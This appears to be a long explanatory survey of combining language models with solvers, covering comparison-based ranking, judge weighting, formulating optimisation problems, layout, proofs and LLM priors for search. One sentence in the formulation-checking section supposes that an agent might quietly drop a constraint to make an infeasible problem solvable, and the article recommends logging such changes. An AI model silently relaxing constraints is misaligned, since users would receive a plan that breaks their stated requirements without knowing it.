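If the task needs only an order, a sorting algorithm can choose the comparisons as it goes. Quicksort compares one item with all the others, splits them into a better and a worse group, and repeats this within each group. For 100 items it needs about 650 comparisons on average, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. A model can also order a short list in a single request, and a merge sort can combine such lists into a longer one. Scoring needs one request per item, or fewer if several items share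 a prompt.

*Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. No method was best on every task. For ranking 200 basketball players by height, asking for each player's height worked best, and with web search the order was almost perfect. Heights are facts a model can recall or look up, and they come in centimetres or inches, so a solver can use them directly.

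Comparing passages worked better than scoring them for judging relevance, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues. On 54 search queries, comparisons and lists reached 0.68 to 0.72 on a similar measure with a maximum of 1, while scoring reached 0.60 to 0.66.

The choice of algorithm also affects the cost. On a similar set of queries, merge sort did about as well as an older method that repeatedly moves a window along the list, at a sixth of the cost. Adding a majority vote to quick sort made it cost about two and a half times as much and, with GPT-5 mini, raised its score only from 0.72 to 0.73. Quality rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget brought about the same small improvement.

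### Combining several judges

Several judges can compare the same items, but they may not be equally reliable. Two papers from 2026, by Qian and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, add a reliability *a*ₖ for each judge *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

A judge with *a*ₖ near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a large *a*ₖ separates items sharply. The program estimates the reliabilities together with the scores and needs no human labels. It gives more weight to judges whose verdicts fit a common ranking.

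Xu and colleagues tested this with six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference ranking came from the weighted model itself, fitted to all the data, so this comparison favors weighting. A comparison with human votes on 20 chatbots is better evidence, and there weighting raised the correlation from an already high 0.970 to 0.996.

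Qian and colleagues combined the judgments of eight small open models on the news summaries. The overall rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 without weights and 0.505 with them. The best single model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, so weighting mainly undid the harm from including weaker judges. Weighting can still be worthwhile, because without human labels nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

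*AGORA* (Ahn, December 2026) applies the same idea to scores and also corrects for how leniently each judge uses the scale. Compared with a plain average of the scores, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.543 to 0.568 on summaries, from 0.703 to 0.729 on chatbot replies, and from 0.434 to 0.439 on translations, averaged over 100 random panels of five judges. Ahn also shows that, in a simplified model, the possible gain is larger the more the judges differ in reliability and disappears when they are all equally reliable.

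None of these methods can detect a bias that most judges share, because they infer reliability only from agreement. A preference for longer text is a likely example. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before the researchers held all summaries to a fixed length, and 57% afterwards. Judges that share this preference would agree with each other and get high weights. Making the items similar in length helps, as does checking a sample against human judgements.

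### Why the strengths do not settle a budget

Suppose the town has a budget of 100, repair A costs 100, and repairs B and C cost 50 each. The town can fund either A alone or B and C together. The solver's choice depends on which version of the fitted numbers it adds up.

| Numbers given to the solver | A | B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average win rates | 0.733 | 0.767 | B and C |
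| Log-strengths | 1.386 | 0.693 | A |
| Log-strengths plus 1 | 2.386 | 2.693 | B and C |

All four versions come from the same 90 comparisons and rank A above B above C. Both sets of log-strengths fit the data equally well, because adding the same constant to every log-strength leaves the differences unchanged. But the constant changes the choice between A and the pair B and C, because it counts once for A and twice for the pair, so the comparisons alone don't determine that choice.

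Strengths also depend on how decisive the judge is, although multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the choice. Suppose a less decisive judge prefers A to B, and B to C, 18 times out of 30 instead of 20. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, and the strengths of A, B and C are 2.25, 1.5 and 1. The solver picks B and C, which total 2.5, over A, even though the repairs themselves haven't changed.

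A win rate measures how easily the judge can tell two items apart, which can have little to do with how much more one is worth. A judge that compares a $10 note with a $9 voucher should pick the note every time. If it does, the fitted gap is infinite, although the difference in value is one dollar.

### Ways to get a usable scale

One remedy is to include anchor items with known or agreed values. Suppose the council has valued two past repairs at 10 and 40 points, and the comparisons put C level with the 10-point repair and A level with the 40-point one. B and C together are then worth more than A only if B is worth more than 30 points. If log-strengths rise linearly with points, B is worth 25 and A is the better choice. A safer option is to add a third anchor worth 30 points and compare B with it. Anchors work only if their values are right and the judge applies the same standard to old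 and new items.

When there are only a few possible plans, the judge or the council can also compare whole plans, such as A alone against B and C together. This avoids adding scores, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows.

If nothing but the ranking is available, rank-order centroid weights turn it into numbers. The item in place *k* out of *n* gets the weight

(1/*n*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

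For three items, the weights are 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. They are the average of all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 and respect the ranking, so using them amounts to treating all those sets as equally likely. With these weights, a plan that satisfies only A scores 0.611, and a plan that satisfies only B and C scores 0.389. Rank-sum weights, another common formula, are 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, which makes the two plans tie. Neither formula contains any information about how much more A matters than B.

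Some decisions need only a ranking. Suppose that no repair has a negative value and that a plan's value is the sum of its repairs' values. If all repairs cost the same and the town can afford two, the top two are the best choice, whatever their exact values. More generally, plan X is at least as good as plan Y if each repair in Y has its own partner in X that ranks at least as high. If A ranks above B and C, then A and C together are at least as good as B and C. The rule can't choose between A alone and B with C, because A can be the partner of only one of them. A town could always fund the top-ranked repair first, but that assumes this repair matters more than any set of lower-ranked ones it displaces.

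The most informative remedy is to test the decision on every scale that fits the ranking. If values are non-negative and add up to 1, this requires checking only *n* extreme scales for *n* items. In the first, the top item has all the value; in the second, the top two share it equally; and so on until all items share it equally. If one plan does at least as well as another on each of these scales, it does so on every scale that fits the ranking.

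In the example, A is ahead by 1 on the first scale, level with B and C on the second, and behind by a third on the last. A is better on 75% of all the scales consistent with the ranking, counted equally. The town could lose at most a third of the total value by choosing A, but all of it by choosing B and C. A cautious council might pick A for that reason, but the ranking alone doesn't require it.

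This test assumes that the ranking is correct, which is a strong assumption for close pairs. Ranking errors matter because a solver tends to select overvalued options. When different scales produce different plans, the useful next step is to learn more about the value gap that determines which plan is better. In this example, that means finding out whether A is worth more than B and C combined.

### Getting ratings from free text

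Another way to get numbers is to have the model answer in words and let a program convert the answer into a rating. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, developed this method for market research in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys, each about one idea for a personal care product. In total, 9,300 Americans, 150 to 400 per survey, had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product.

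For each respondent, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash received a description of the person, including details such as age and income where known, and a picture of the product idea. When prompted for a number, the models mostly gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people had answered 4 or 5.

In the new method, the model writes a short statement about whether it would buy the product. An embedding model then turns the statement into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program compares this vector with those of five anchor statements, which range from very unlikely to very likely to buy. If *c*ᵣ is the similarity to the anchor for rating *r* and *c*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five, the probability of rating *r* is

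(*c*ᵣ − *c*ₘᵢₙ) / Σₖ (*c*ₖ − *c*ₘᵢₙ).

For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.44 give probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.28, and an average rating of 3.88. Maier and colleagues averaged the probabilities over six sets of anchors. They also tried having the same language model convert its statement into a rating.

In the table, the product figure is the correlation between simulated and real average ratings across the 57 products, as a percentage of the correlation between two halves of the human sample. The distribution figure measures how closely the distribution of simulated ratings matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

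| Method | GPT-4o, products | GPT-4o, distribution | Gemini, products | Gemini, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Text, rated by the model | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Text, rated by similarity | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

Rating by similarity clearly gave more realistic distributions, but it is less certain that it tells good products from bad ones better than direct rating does. When GPT-4o received a written description of the product instead of a picture, direct ratings reached 90% on the product measure and similarity ratings reached 83%.

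Simulated ratings can also have a realistic distribution but be a poor guide to which products people prefer. When Maier and colleagues left out the description of the person, Gemini's distribution figure rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its product figure fell from 91% to 16%.

The researchers also adjusted the anchor statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. The gaps between products remain unreliable because the simulated averages were much more spread out than the real ones. The formula has an optional setting that makes each distribution wider or narrower. Before a solver adds up such ratings or weighs them against costs, someone has to calibrate them against real answers, just as comparisons need anchor items.

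## Letting the model write the problem and a solver compute the answer

A language model can supply scores to a solver that somebody else has set up, but it can also write the problem itself, as code, an equation or an optimisation problem, and leave the computing to the solver. The answer is then exact for the problem as written, which may not be the problem the user described.

### From a question to a program

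In the simplest version, the model writes a short program for the code tool described earlier. Researchers call this program-aided reasoning. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) credits PAL, a 2023 system, with pioneering it.

Such a program spells out how to get the answer. When the model writes an equation or an optimisation problem instead, it only states what the answer must satisfy, because the solver already contains the procedure for finding it. *SemOPT* (2026) divides the work into three stages: a description in ordinary language, a formulation with variables, an objective and constraints, and the solver code that implements it. Mistakes can enter when the description is turned into a formulation or when the formulation is turned into code.

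Suppose a town's roads manager writes the following:

> The crew has 60 hours this month. There are 40 potholes and 25 broken street lights. A pothole takes two hours and earns 3 points on the council's scale. A light takes three hours and earns 5. We promised to fill at least 12 potholes. Which jobs earn the most points?

The model's task is to turn this into a formulation:

- Variables: *x* potholes and *y* lights, both whole numbers
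- Objective: maximize 3*x* + 5*y*
- Crew time: 2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 60
- Promise: *x* ≥ 12
- Jobs available: *x* ≤ 40 and 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 25

The solver returns 12 potholes and 12 lights, for 96 points. You can check this by hand. Lights earn slightly more per hour than potholes, so the best plan fills only the 12 potholes the town has promised and spends the remaining 36 hours on lights.

Suppose the model misreads "at least" as "at most" and writes *x* ≤ 12. The solver returns no potholes and 20 lights, for 100 points, and correctly reports that no plan does better under these constraints. The crew would break the promise completely. Nothing in the output shows the mistake, and the wrong plan scores higher than the right one.

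### When the model computes the plan itself

The alternative is to have the model write the best plan directly. Guo and Bereyhi tested this in October 2026 in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, using two smaller reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used three families of problems, with 30 random instances at each size.

In the first family, the model divides a power budget among radio channels to maximize the total data rate. The textbook solution, called water-filling, treats each channel as part of an uneven floor and the power as water poured over it. If the floor heights are 1, 2 and 6 and there are 5 units of power, the water settles at level 4, so the channels get 3, 2 and 0 units. In the second family, the model maximizes the data rate per unit of power used, which requires solving a series of water-filling problems. In the third, the model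 looks among the points that satisfy several constraints for the one closest to a given target. The problems in this family are random and don't match any standard textbook case.

An answer was valid if it had the right format and number of values and met every constraint. In the first family, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time with 90 channels. Gemini did so more than half the time up to 170 channels, but none of its answers was optimal with 190 or more. The second family was harder, and o4-mini found the optimum in only about 3% of instances with 40 channels. Only Gemini attempted the third family. It gave a valid answer in 93% of instances with 30 variables and 13% with 60, even though it had up to five tries and the equality constraint could be off by 0.001.

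Many invalid answers were nearly right. In one instance with 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini's plan used 60.4482 units of power. The paper prints the plan's first few values, in which each channel that receives power gets about 0.0045 too much. This suggests that the model used the right method but set the water level slightly too high, which repeated the error across roughly a hundred channels. A program could have repaired the plan by scaling every value down by about 0.7%. At larger sizes, the most common failure was returning a list of the wrong length.

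The models did better when a checking program reported each error and they could try up to five times. With this feedback, o4-mini gave valid answers to more than half of the problems in the first family at sizes up to 130 channels, and Gemini did so for more than 90% at 200 channels. But a model with a checking program is already a partial hybrid, and conventional solvers usually need only milliseconds for these problems.

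*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a June 2026 survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues, puts the practical limit of direct optimisation at about 20 variables, while solvers can handle millions. The figure of 20 seems to come from experiments with GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Guo and Bereyhi show that newer models can go well beyond it on a familiar problem, and stronger models than theirs would probably go further. Even so, a solver can prove that its plan is optimal for the problem as formulated, while a model's list of numbers comes with no such proof. Peran and colleagues think direct optimisation is best suited to problems that are hard to state formally, or where each trial is expensive and background knowledge reduces the number of trials needed.

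### Engineering equations

Many engineering problems come down to an equation that can't be rearranged to give the unknown. For instance, finding a satellite's position can require solving *x* − 0.6 sin *x* = 0.6. The Newton–Raphson method starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. If *f*(*x*) is the left side minus the right and *f*′(*x*) is its slope, each new guess is

*x* − *f*(*x*) / *f*′(*x*).

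Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.1552, 1.1469 and 1.1469 again, so the answer to three decimals is 1.147.

In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave 100 such problems in words to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, the model gave the number directly. In the other, it wrote the equation and a starting guess, and a Newton–Raphson program computed the answer. The direct answers were off by 77% to 124% on average, depending on the model, and the solver's answers by 23% to 30%. The table shows the average error by field.

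| Field | Problems | Direct answer | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 16 | 510% | 35% |
| Chemical engineering | 12 | 46% | 39% |
| Thermodynamics | 16 | 39% | 39% |
| Orbital mechanics | 16 | 30% | 27% |
| Heat transfer | 11 | 27% | 17% |
| Structural engineering | 13 | 22% | 13% |
| Fluid mechanics | 16 | 8% | 7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from electronics. Across the other 84 problems, the average error falls only from about 28% to 24%.

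The electronics figure is doubtful. These problems ask for the voltage across a diode, which should always lie between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts at room temperature for the range of circuits Kodathala and Vunnam describe. Answering 0.7 volts every time would never give an error much above 50%, so an average error of 510% suggests a few wildly wrong answers, mixed-up units or faulty reference values. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the large errors to the exponential term in the equation, which turns a small error in voltage into a large error in current, but the problems don't ask for the current.

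Other parts of the design make the figures hard to interpret. The reference answers are rounded to three decimals, so if the true value is 0.0014, a model that answers 0.0014 is counted as 40% too high. The program rounded the solver's results in the same way. It also decided when to stop by comparing each guess with the known answer, which a real user wouldn't have. Because the direct prompt asked for an immediate number, the study doesn't show how the models would do with long reasoning or a code tool.

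The errors that remain after adding the solver may be the most useful result. Newton–Raphson is accurate when it has the right equation and a reasonable starting point, so an average error of 24% means many of the equations, starting points or reference answers were wrong. Kodathala and Vunnam blame the lack of improvement in thermodynamics on wrongly written equations and poor starting points.

### Stating the problem or programming the search

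A model with a code tool can write its own search algorithm, or it can state the constraints and call a solver. Wang and colleagues compared these options on 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, with 4,577 instances in total. The models either wrote an algorithm in plain Python or described the problem to OR-Tools, Google's free solver. To describe it, they used either Python commands or MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were correct.

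| Model | Own algorithm | Solver, through Python | Solver, through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% (81.2%) | 70.2% (89.3%) | 52.2% (92.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 54.4% (92.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% (60.9%) | 43.9% (83.9%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

Every model solved the most instances when it called the solver through Python. The models' own algorithms were the most likely to return a wrong answer, and some of them returned a workable plan that wasn't the best one. This almost never happened with the solver, which either proved that its answer was optimal or ran out of time.

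MiniZinc uses the same solver, so its totals are probably lower because the models write the language less well. But when a MiniZinc program did return an answer, the answer was right more often, perhaps because MiniZinc rejects badly formed problems before the solver starts. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer MiniZinc.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to make their programs fast. The programs ran only slightly faster on average, and DeepSeek's formulations became clearly less reliable, so the researchers recommend that models concentrate on stating the problem.

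A model can do much better when it is able to revise its work. Szeider built an agent that writes constraint programs, runs them, reads the results and tries again, up to 28 times per problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in a benchmark, while the best fixed procedure solved about 70%. In one puzzle, the numbers were too long for the solver, so the agent reformulated the problem digit by digit with carries.

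Before this test, though, Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 of the benchmark's reference formulations. The perfect score therefore applies to clearly worded problems, whereas a roads manager's email may be as vague as the descriptions that needed clarifying.

### How formulations go wrong

Error messages help an agent only when something visibly fails. Peran and colleagues report that pure coding errors make up 21% to 31% of failures. In the rest, the program runs but solves the wrong problem. *COOPA* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which about 95% of the generated code ran. Of the formulation errors, 56% were omissions, 30% were mistakes in translating the objective or a constraint, and 13% were misunderstandings of the text.

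Many of the formulations that run can still be wrong. On RetailOpt-190, a set of retail planning problems in which several constraints interact, the solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. *NLData2Opt* (2026) also reports that more programs ran than produced the correct objective value.

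Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by hand. They examined 750 wrong answers for which the model's formulation had allowed something that the real constraints ruled out. Every one came from a mistranslation of the text:

- In 38% of cases, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description.
- In 36%, the model and the checking program interpreted the output format differently.
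- In 16%, the model had taken the problem for a famous one. For example, in a problem about a buyer who may skip some markets, it required a visit to every market.
- In 10%, it had misread special values in the data, such as a zero or a negative number.

The format errors might matter less to a person reading the plan than to a checking program. The dropped constraints matter more than the format errors and are hard to spot, because every remaining line of the formulation may be correct.

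A model can also omit a constraint because the problem description never mentions it. In a network flow problem, whatever enters a junction must also leave it, a rule most people would consider too obvious to write down. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a model that left this rule out at first. The model identified the task as similar to a standard maximum-flow problem, and it included the rule when asked to write that problem. Comparing a formulation with the most similar textbook problem is therefore a useful way to find missing constraints, although it could also encourage forcing a new problem into a familiar form.

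Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the problems tested. The best results in the survey by Peran and colleagues are 97.3% on NL4Opt, a set of short linear problems, 57% on problems from industry, and 31.1% on RetailOpt-190. They also report that 15% to 54% of the reference answers in some benchmarks are wrong. A wrong formulation can also produce the correct final number. In one analysis they cite, a formulation could reach the right optimum with only half of the required constraints, because the missing ones didn't affect the result.

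### Arranging a room

The same division of labour applies to spatial layout. A program that furnishes virtual rooms, for instance to train robots, needs exact coordinates for every object. A language model can describe typical arrangements, such as a lamp beside a sofa, but the coordinates it produces tend to make objects overlap or stick out through a wall.

In *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 stated relations such as "coffee table, in front of, sofa", choosing from ten types. A search program then looked for positions that satisfied as many relations as possible, while never allowing objects to overlap or lie outside the room.

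For example, a room is 3.4 metres wide and has a 2-metre sofa centred 2 metres from the left wall. A lamp 0.4 metres wide should stand beside the sofa with a gap of 0.1 metres. On the right, the lamp's centre would be at 2 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.3 metres and its right edge at 3.5 metres, outside the room. The program therefore tries the left side, where the lamp fits with its centre at 0.7 metres.

People ranked four layouts of the same furniture in bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. A layout scored 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for last. Layouts computed from relations averaged 0.706, while layouts from coordinates that GPT-4 wrote directly averaged 0.364, no better than random placement without overlaps (0.369). However, lining the furniture up along the walls reached 0.645, so much of the benefit in ordinary rooms didn't require a language model.

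A year later, a harder test in *LayoutVLM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reversed part of this result. It used 11 types of room with up to 80 objects each. Holodeck scored 5.6 out of 100, while LayoutGPT, which writes coordinates directly, scored 16.6. The score combines physical plausibility with GPT-4o's rating of how well the layout follows the instructions. Holodeck's search often couldn't find places for so many objects.

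LayoutVLM, which scored 58.8, has the model supply rough coordinates and relations between objects. It discards any relation that the model's coordinates contradict, then gradually moves all the objects to reduce overlaps and broken relations. Both kinds of information help, as the score fell to 41.0 without the starting coordinates and to 6.7 when the system used the model's coordinates without optimisation.

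Most of LayoutVLM's advantage over LayoutGPT, which writes coordinates directly, came from keeping furniture inside the room, where LayoutVLM scored 94.9 and LayoutGPT 24.2. LayoutGPT was slightly better at avoiding collisions, and GPT-4o rated its positions and rotations a little higher. The model already placed furniture roughly where it belonged, and the optimiser mainly corrected the geometry.

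Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *R³L* that the relations models infer are often unreliable too, and that errors build up along a chain, as when a lamp's position depends on a table's, the table's on a sofa's and the sofa's on a window's. That may be one reason why newer systems don't rely on relations alone. *HOG-Layout* (2026), for example, combines them with starting coordinates.

In *SceneSmith*, by Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026), the model writes positions itself again, but with tools that check for collisions and snap a chair to a table. An optimiser then moves overlapping objects to the nearest free position, and a physics simulation lets unstable ones settle. Fewer than 2% of objects collided, compared with 3% to 29% in earlier systems, although the rooms held three to six times as many objects. This shows that a model can write coordinates successfully if conventional programs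 check and correct them. It doesn't show that coordinates are better than relations, because Pfaff and colleagues changed many things at once.

*NaLA* (2026) instead trains a model to read 3D shapes and output positions as continuous quantities, without writing digits or relations as text. If that approach works widely, layout systems may rely less on a separate solver.

### Proofs that a program checks

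Computer-checked mathematics is closely related to these systems. The model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The program only has to reject any wrong step, not find the proof.

The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody could read that many lines carefully enough to rule out a mistake, but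 Lean's checker can go through all of them.

The checker can't verify that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. People still have to read the theorem to confirm that, as they do with a formulation. This is much easier for a famous conjecture, which mathematicians can state in a few lines and have studied for generations, than for a town's maintenance plan.

### Checking a formulation

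The roads example shows how several simple checks work. The first is to store the units with every number in the formulation, so that a program can catch mismatches. Crew time in hours, divided by hours per job, gives a number of jobs. If the model enters the 60 hours as 3,600 minutes but leaves the jobs at 2 and 3 hours, a solver without this check will schedule all 40 potholes and all 25 lights.

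Small cases with known answers test the logic. With exactly 24 hours, the crew can fill only the 12 promised potholes, for 36 points. The misread version gives eight lights and 40 points instead, which exposes the error. Working out the expected answer from the original description is best, because someone who starts from the formulation may repeat its mistake.

With 23 hours, the crew can't keep the promise, so the correct formulation is infeasible, meaning no plan satisfies every constraint. The solver still returns a plan for the misread formulation. An infeasibility report can therefore be the right answer. Many solvers can also list a small group of conflicting constraints, which the user should see. If an agent's only instruction is to return a plan, it might drop the promise to make the problem solvable, so the system should record every constraint that the agent removes or relaxes.

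Another check is to change one number and see whether the result changes. Raising the promise from 12 potholes to 15 lowers the correct optimum from 96 points to 95. In the misread version, the optimum stays at 100, which suggests that the promise isn't working as intended. ReLoop, a system described by Peran and colleagues, automates such tests. It raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations on RetailOpt-190 from 22.6% to 31.1%, but more than two thirds were still wrong.

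An unchanged answer doesn't always mean an error, either. Raising the number of broken lights from 25 to 26 doesn't change the answer even in the correct version, because the crew only has time for 12. The test is clearer if the change is large enough to affect the best plan. With only 10 broken lights, the best plan should be 15 potholes and 10 lights, for 95 points. *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to construct simplified questions about the original problem, so the language model doesn't have to invent the tests.

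Finally, the system should restate the formulation in words for the user. The restatement has to come from the formulation alone, since a model that can also see the original request may repeat what the user wrote. A fixed template is safer, because it turns *x* ≤ 12 into "fill no more than 12 potholes" every time. The roads manager can then see that this is the opposite of what the town promised, without needing to understand inequalities. To catch omissions, the system can also show each sentence of the request next to the constraint derived from it and flag any sentence without one.

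## Using the model's knowledge to guide estimation and search

Sometimes a solver has a well-stated problem but too little data to solve it quickly. A robot looking for a cup can calculate which room to search next, but it starts with no information about where people keep cups. A language model can supply that kind of background knowledge. The solver can use this knowledge as a prior, as an input to a regression, as a suggestion of where to search, or as preferences from which a program learns what to aim for. The harm from a wrong contribution depends largely on whether later data can correct it.

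### Priors about where things are

Suppose a language model puts the probability that a cup is in the kitchen at 0.6, in the living room at 0.3 and in the bedroom at 0.1. A robot searches the kitchen. If the cup is there, the search has an 80% chance of finding it, but the robot finds nothing.

Bayes' rule multiplies each room's prior probability by the chance of that result if the cup were in that room. For the kitchen, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The other rooms keep their 0.3 and 0.1, because a search of the kitchen always finds nothing if the cup is elsewhere. The three products add up to 0.52, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities.

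| Room | Prior | Chance of finding nothing | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Living room | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Bedroom | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The robot should try the living room next. If it searched the kitchen again instead and found nothing, the kitchen's probability would drop to about 0.06. The model's guess determines where the robot starts, but the search results soon outweigh it. But a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the robot sees, so the program should give every room at least a small probability.

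Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, built a robot planner called CoCo-TAMP that works this way. To get the prior, it gives GPT-4o a multiple-choice question, such as whether a toaster is in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage, and uses the probabilities of the answer letters. The model never has to write a number. The chance of missing an object depends on how much of the room the robot can see. If it sees a share *v* of the surfaces and overlooks 1% of the objects in view, it misses an object that is there with probability

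(1 − *v*) + 0.01*v*.

The 20% in the cup example corresponds to seeing about 81% of the kitchen.

CoCo-TAMP also learns from objects the robot comes across by chance. People tend to keep similar things together, so a saucer in the living room suggests the cup is there too. GPT-4o describes what each object is for, an embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the similarity *s* of two vectors determines how strong the evidence is. With *R* rooms and a positive *s*, the planner sets the probability that the two objects share a room to *s* + (1 − *s*)/*R*. For three rooms and a similarity of 0.4, the probability is 0.6 for the same room and 0.2 for each of the other two. Seeing the saucer in the living room therefore triples that room's weight relative to the others. Some objects, such as light switches, are found throughout the house, so GPT-4o first checks whether the rule makes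 sense for the object.

In simulations of six home layouts with 50 homes each, this system cut planning and execution time by 62.7% on average, compared with a baseline that started from equal probabilities and used no knowledge from the model. The objects' positions came from a dataset of sensible household arrangements, so the model's common sense was usually right. A real robot in a mock two-room apartment needed 100 seconds instead of 365.

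The two kinds of knowledge partly overlap. In homes with 6 rooms and 12 surfaces, the baseline took about 1,205 seconds longer than the full system. Using only the prior took 248 seconds longer than the full system, and using only the rule about similar objects took 185 seconds longer. In the two layouts with the most surfaces, the prior alone provided less than half of the full system's gain over the baseline, while the rule about similar objects provided most or all of it.

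Kim and colleagues also tried letting GPT-4o update the probabilities itself. After each search, the prompt described the current belief, the place searched and the result, and the model's answer probabilities became the new belief. When the researchers placed objects at random, this variant failed in three of five trials because it exceeded the limit of 100 new plans. The variants that used Bayes' rule completed every trial. The model probably kept favouring the usual places after the robot had searched them, whereas Bayes' rule always lowers a place's probability after a failed search.

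The results for ordinary homes are less one-sided. The researchers write that updates by the model took longer than the baseline, but their figures show that they took less time in all six layouts, although the robot sometimes had to replan more often. Updates by the model seem to work tolerably well when common sense holds and to fail when the evidence contradicts it. Five trials are too few to say how often they fail.

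### Predictions as inputs to a regression

A regression uses past examples to estimate how one quantity depends on others. If the model's prediction is one of the inputs, the data determine how much weight it gets. Suppose a model estimates the cost of three past repairs at $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and they actually cost $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000. The estimates are much too low, but the line

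cost = $10,000 + 2 × estimate

fits them perfectly, so a new estimate of $35,000 becomes a prediction of $80,000. If the estimates had nothing to do with the costs, then with enough examples the slope would come out near zero and the regression would ignore them. A regression can therefore correct a badly scaled estimate, but it can't add information that the estimate lacks.

*Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (Tchuindjo and Khattab, 2025) uses a small neural network for this correction. In its method, MENTAT, the language model reviews a large batch of its own mistakes and rewrites its prompt, repeating this for three rounds. It then makes three separate predictions for each item. The network takes these predictions, sorted by size, along with their average, spread, minimum and maximum, and learns from labelled examples to combine them into one number.

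They tested it on three tasks: finding how far into a mathematical solution the first error occurs, judging how much better one answer is than another, and grading school essays. The baseline without a large language model was NeoBERT, a text model with 250 million parameters, trained on the same examples. The table shows each method's squared error with 500 labelled examples, divided by the squared error from always guessing the average, so a value of 1 is no better than that guess.

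| Method | Mathematical errors | Comparing answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoBERT | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 0.78 | 2.18 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5, rewritten prompt, average of three | 0.51 | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, full MENTAT | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The network made the most difference on the task of comparing answers. GPT-5's own numbers were worse than guessing the average, and MENTAT reduced the error by more than half. But a measure of agreement that also rewards ordering the items correctly hardly changed (from 0.31 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the network had mostly learned to rescale the predictions. The predictions needed rescaling because 87% of those from GPT ended in .0 or .5, much like the bunched scores described earlier.

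More labels can make the large model unnecessary. With 1,500 examples of compared answers, NeoBERT reached an error of 0.60, lower than any version of MENTAT reached with 500. Tchuindjo and Khattab don't report MENTAT's result with 1,500, so the two might be close with equal data. But on the mathematical task, where the method has to follow an argument, NeoBERT learned almost nothing from 500 examples.

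### Finding good settings with few experiments

Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings, such as the temperature and concentration that give a chemical reaction its highest yield, when each trial is expensive. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result of every untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function then picks the next trial, favouring settings with good predicted results or high uncertainty. One common formula adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. If one temperature has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 65% with an uncertainty of 10, a multiple of one gives scores of 72 and 75, so the chemist tries the second. The result updates the predictions, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

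At the start of a search there are few results, so the early trials are close to guesses. A language model with some knowledge of chemistry may choose better ones. Systems differ in when they use the model and how they limit the damage when it is wrong.

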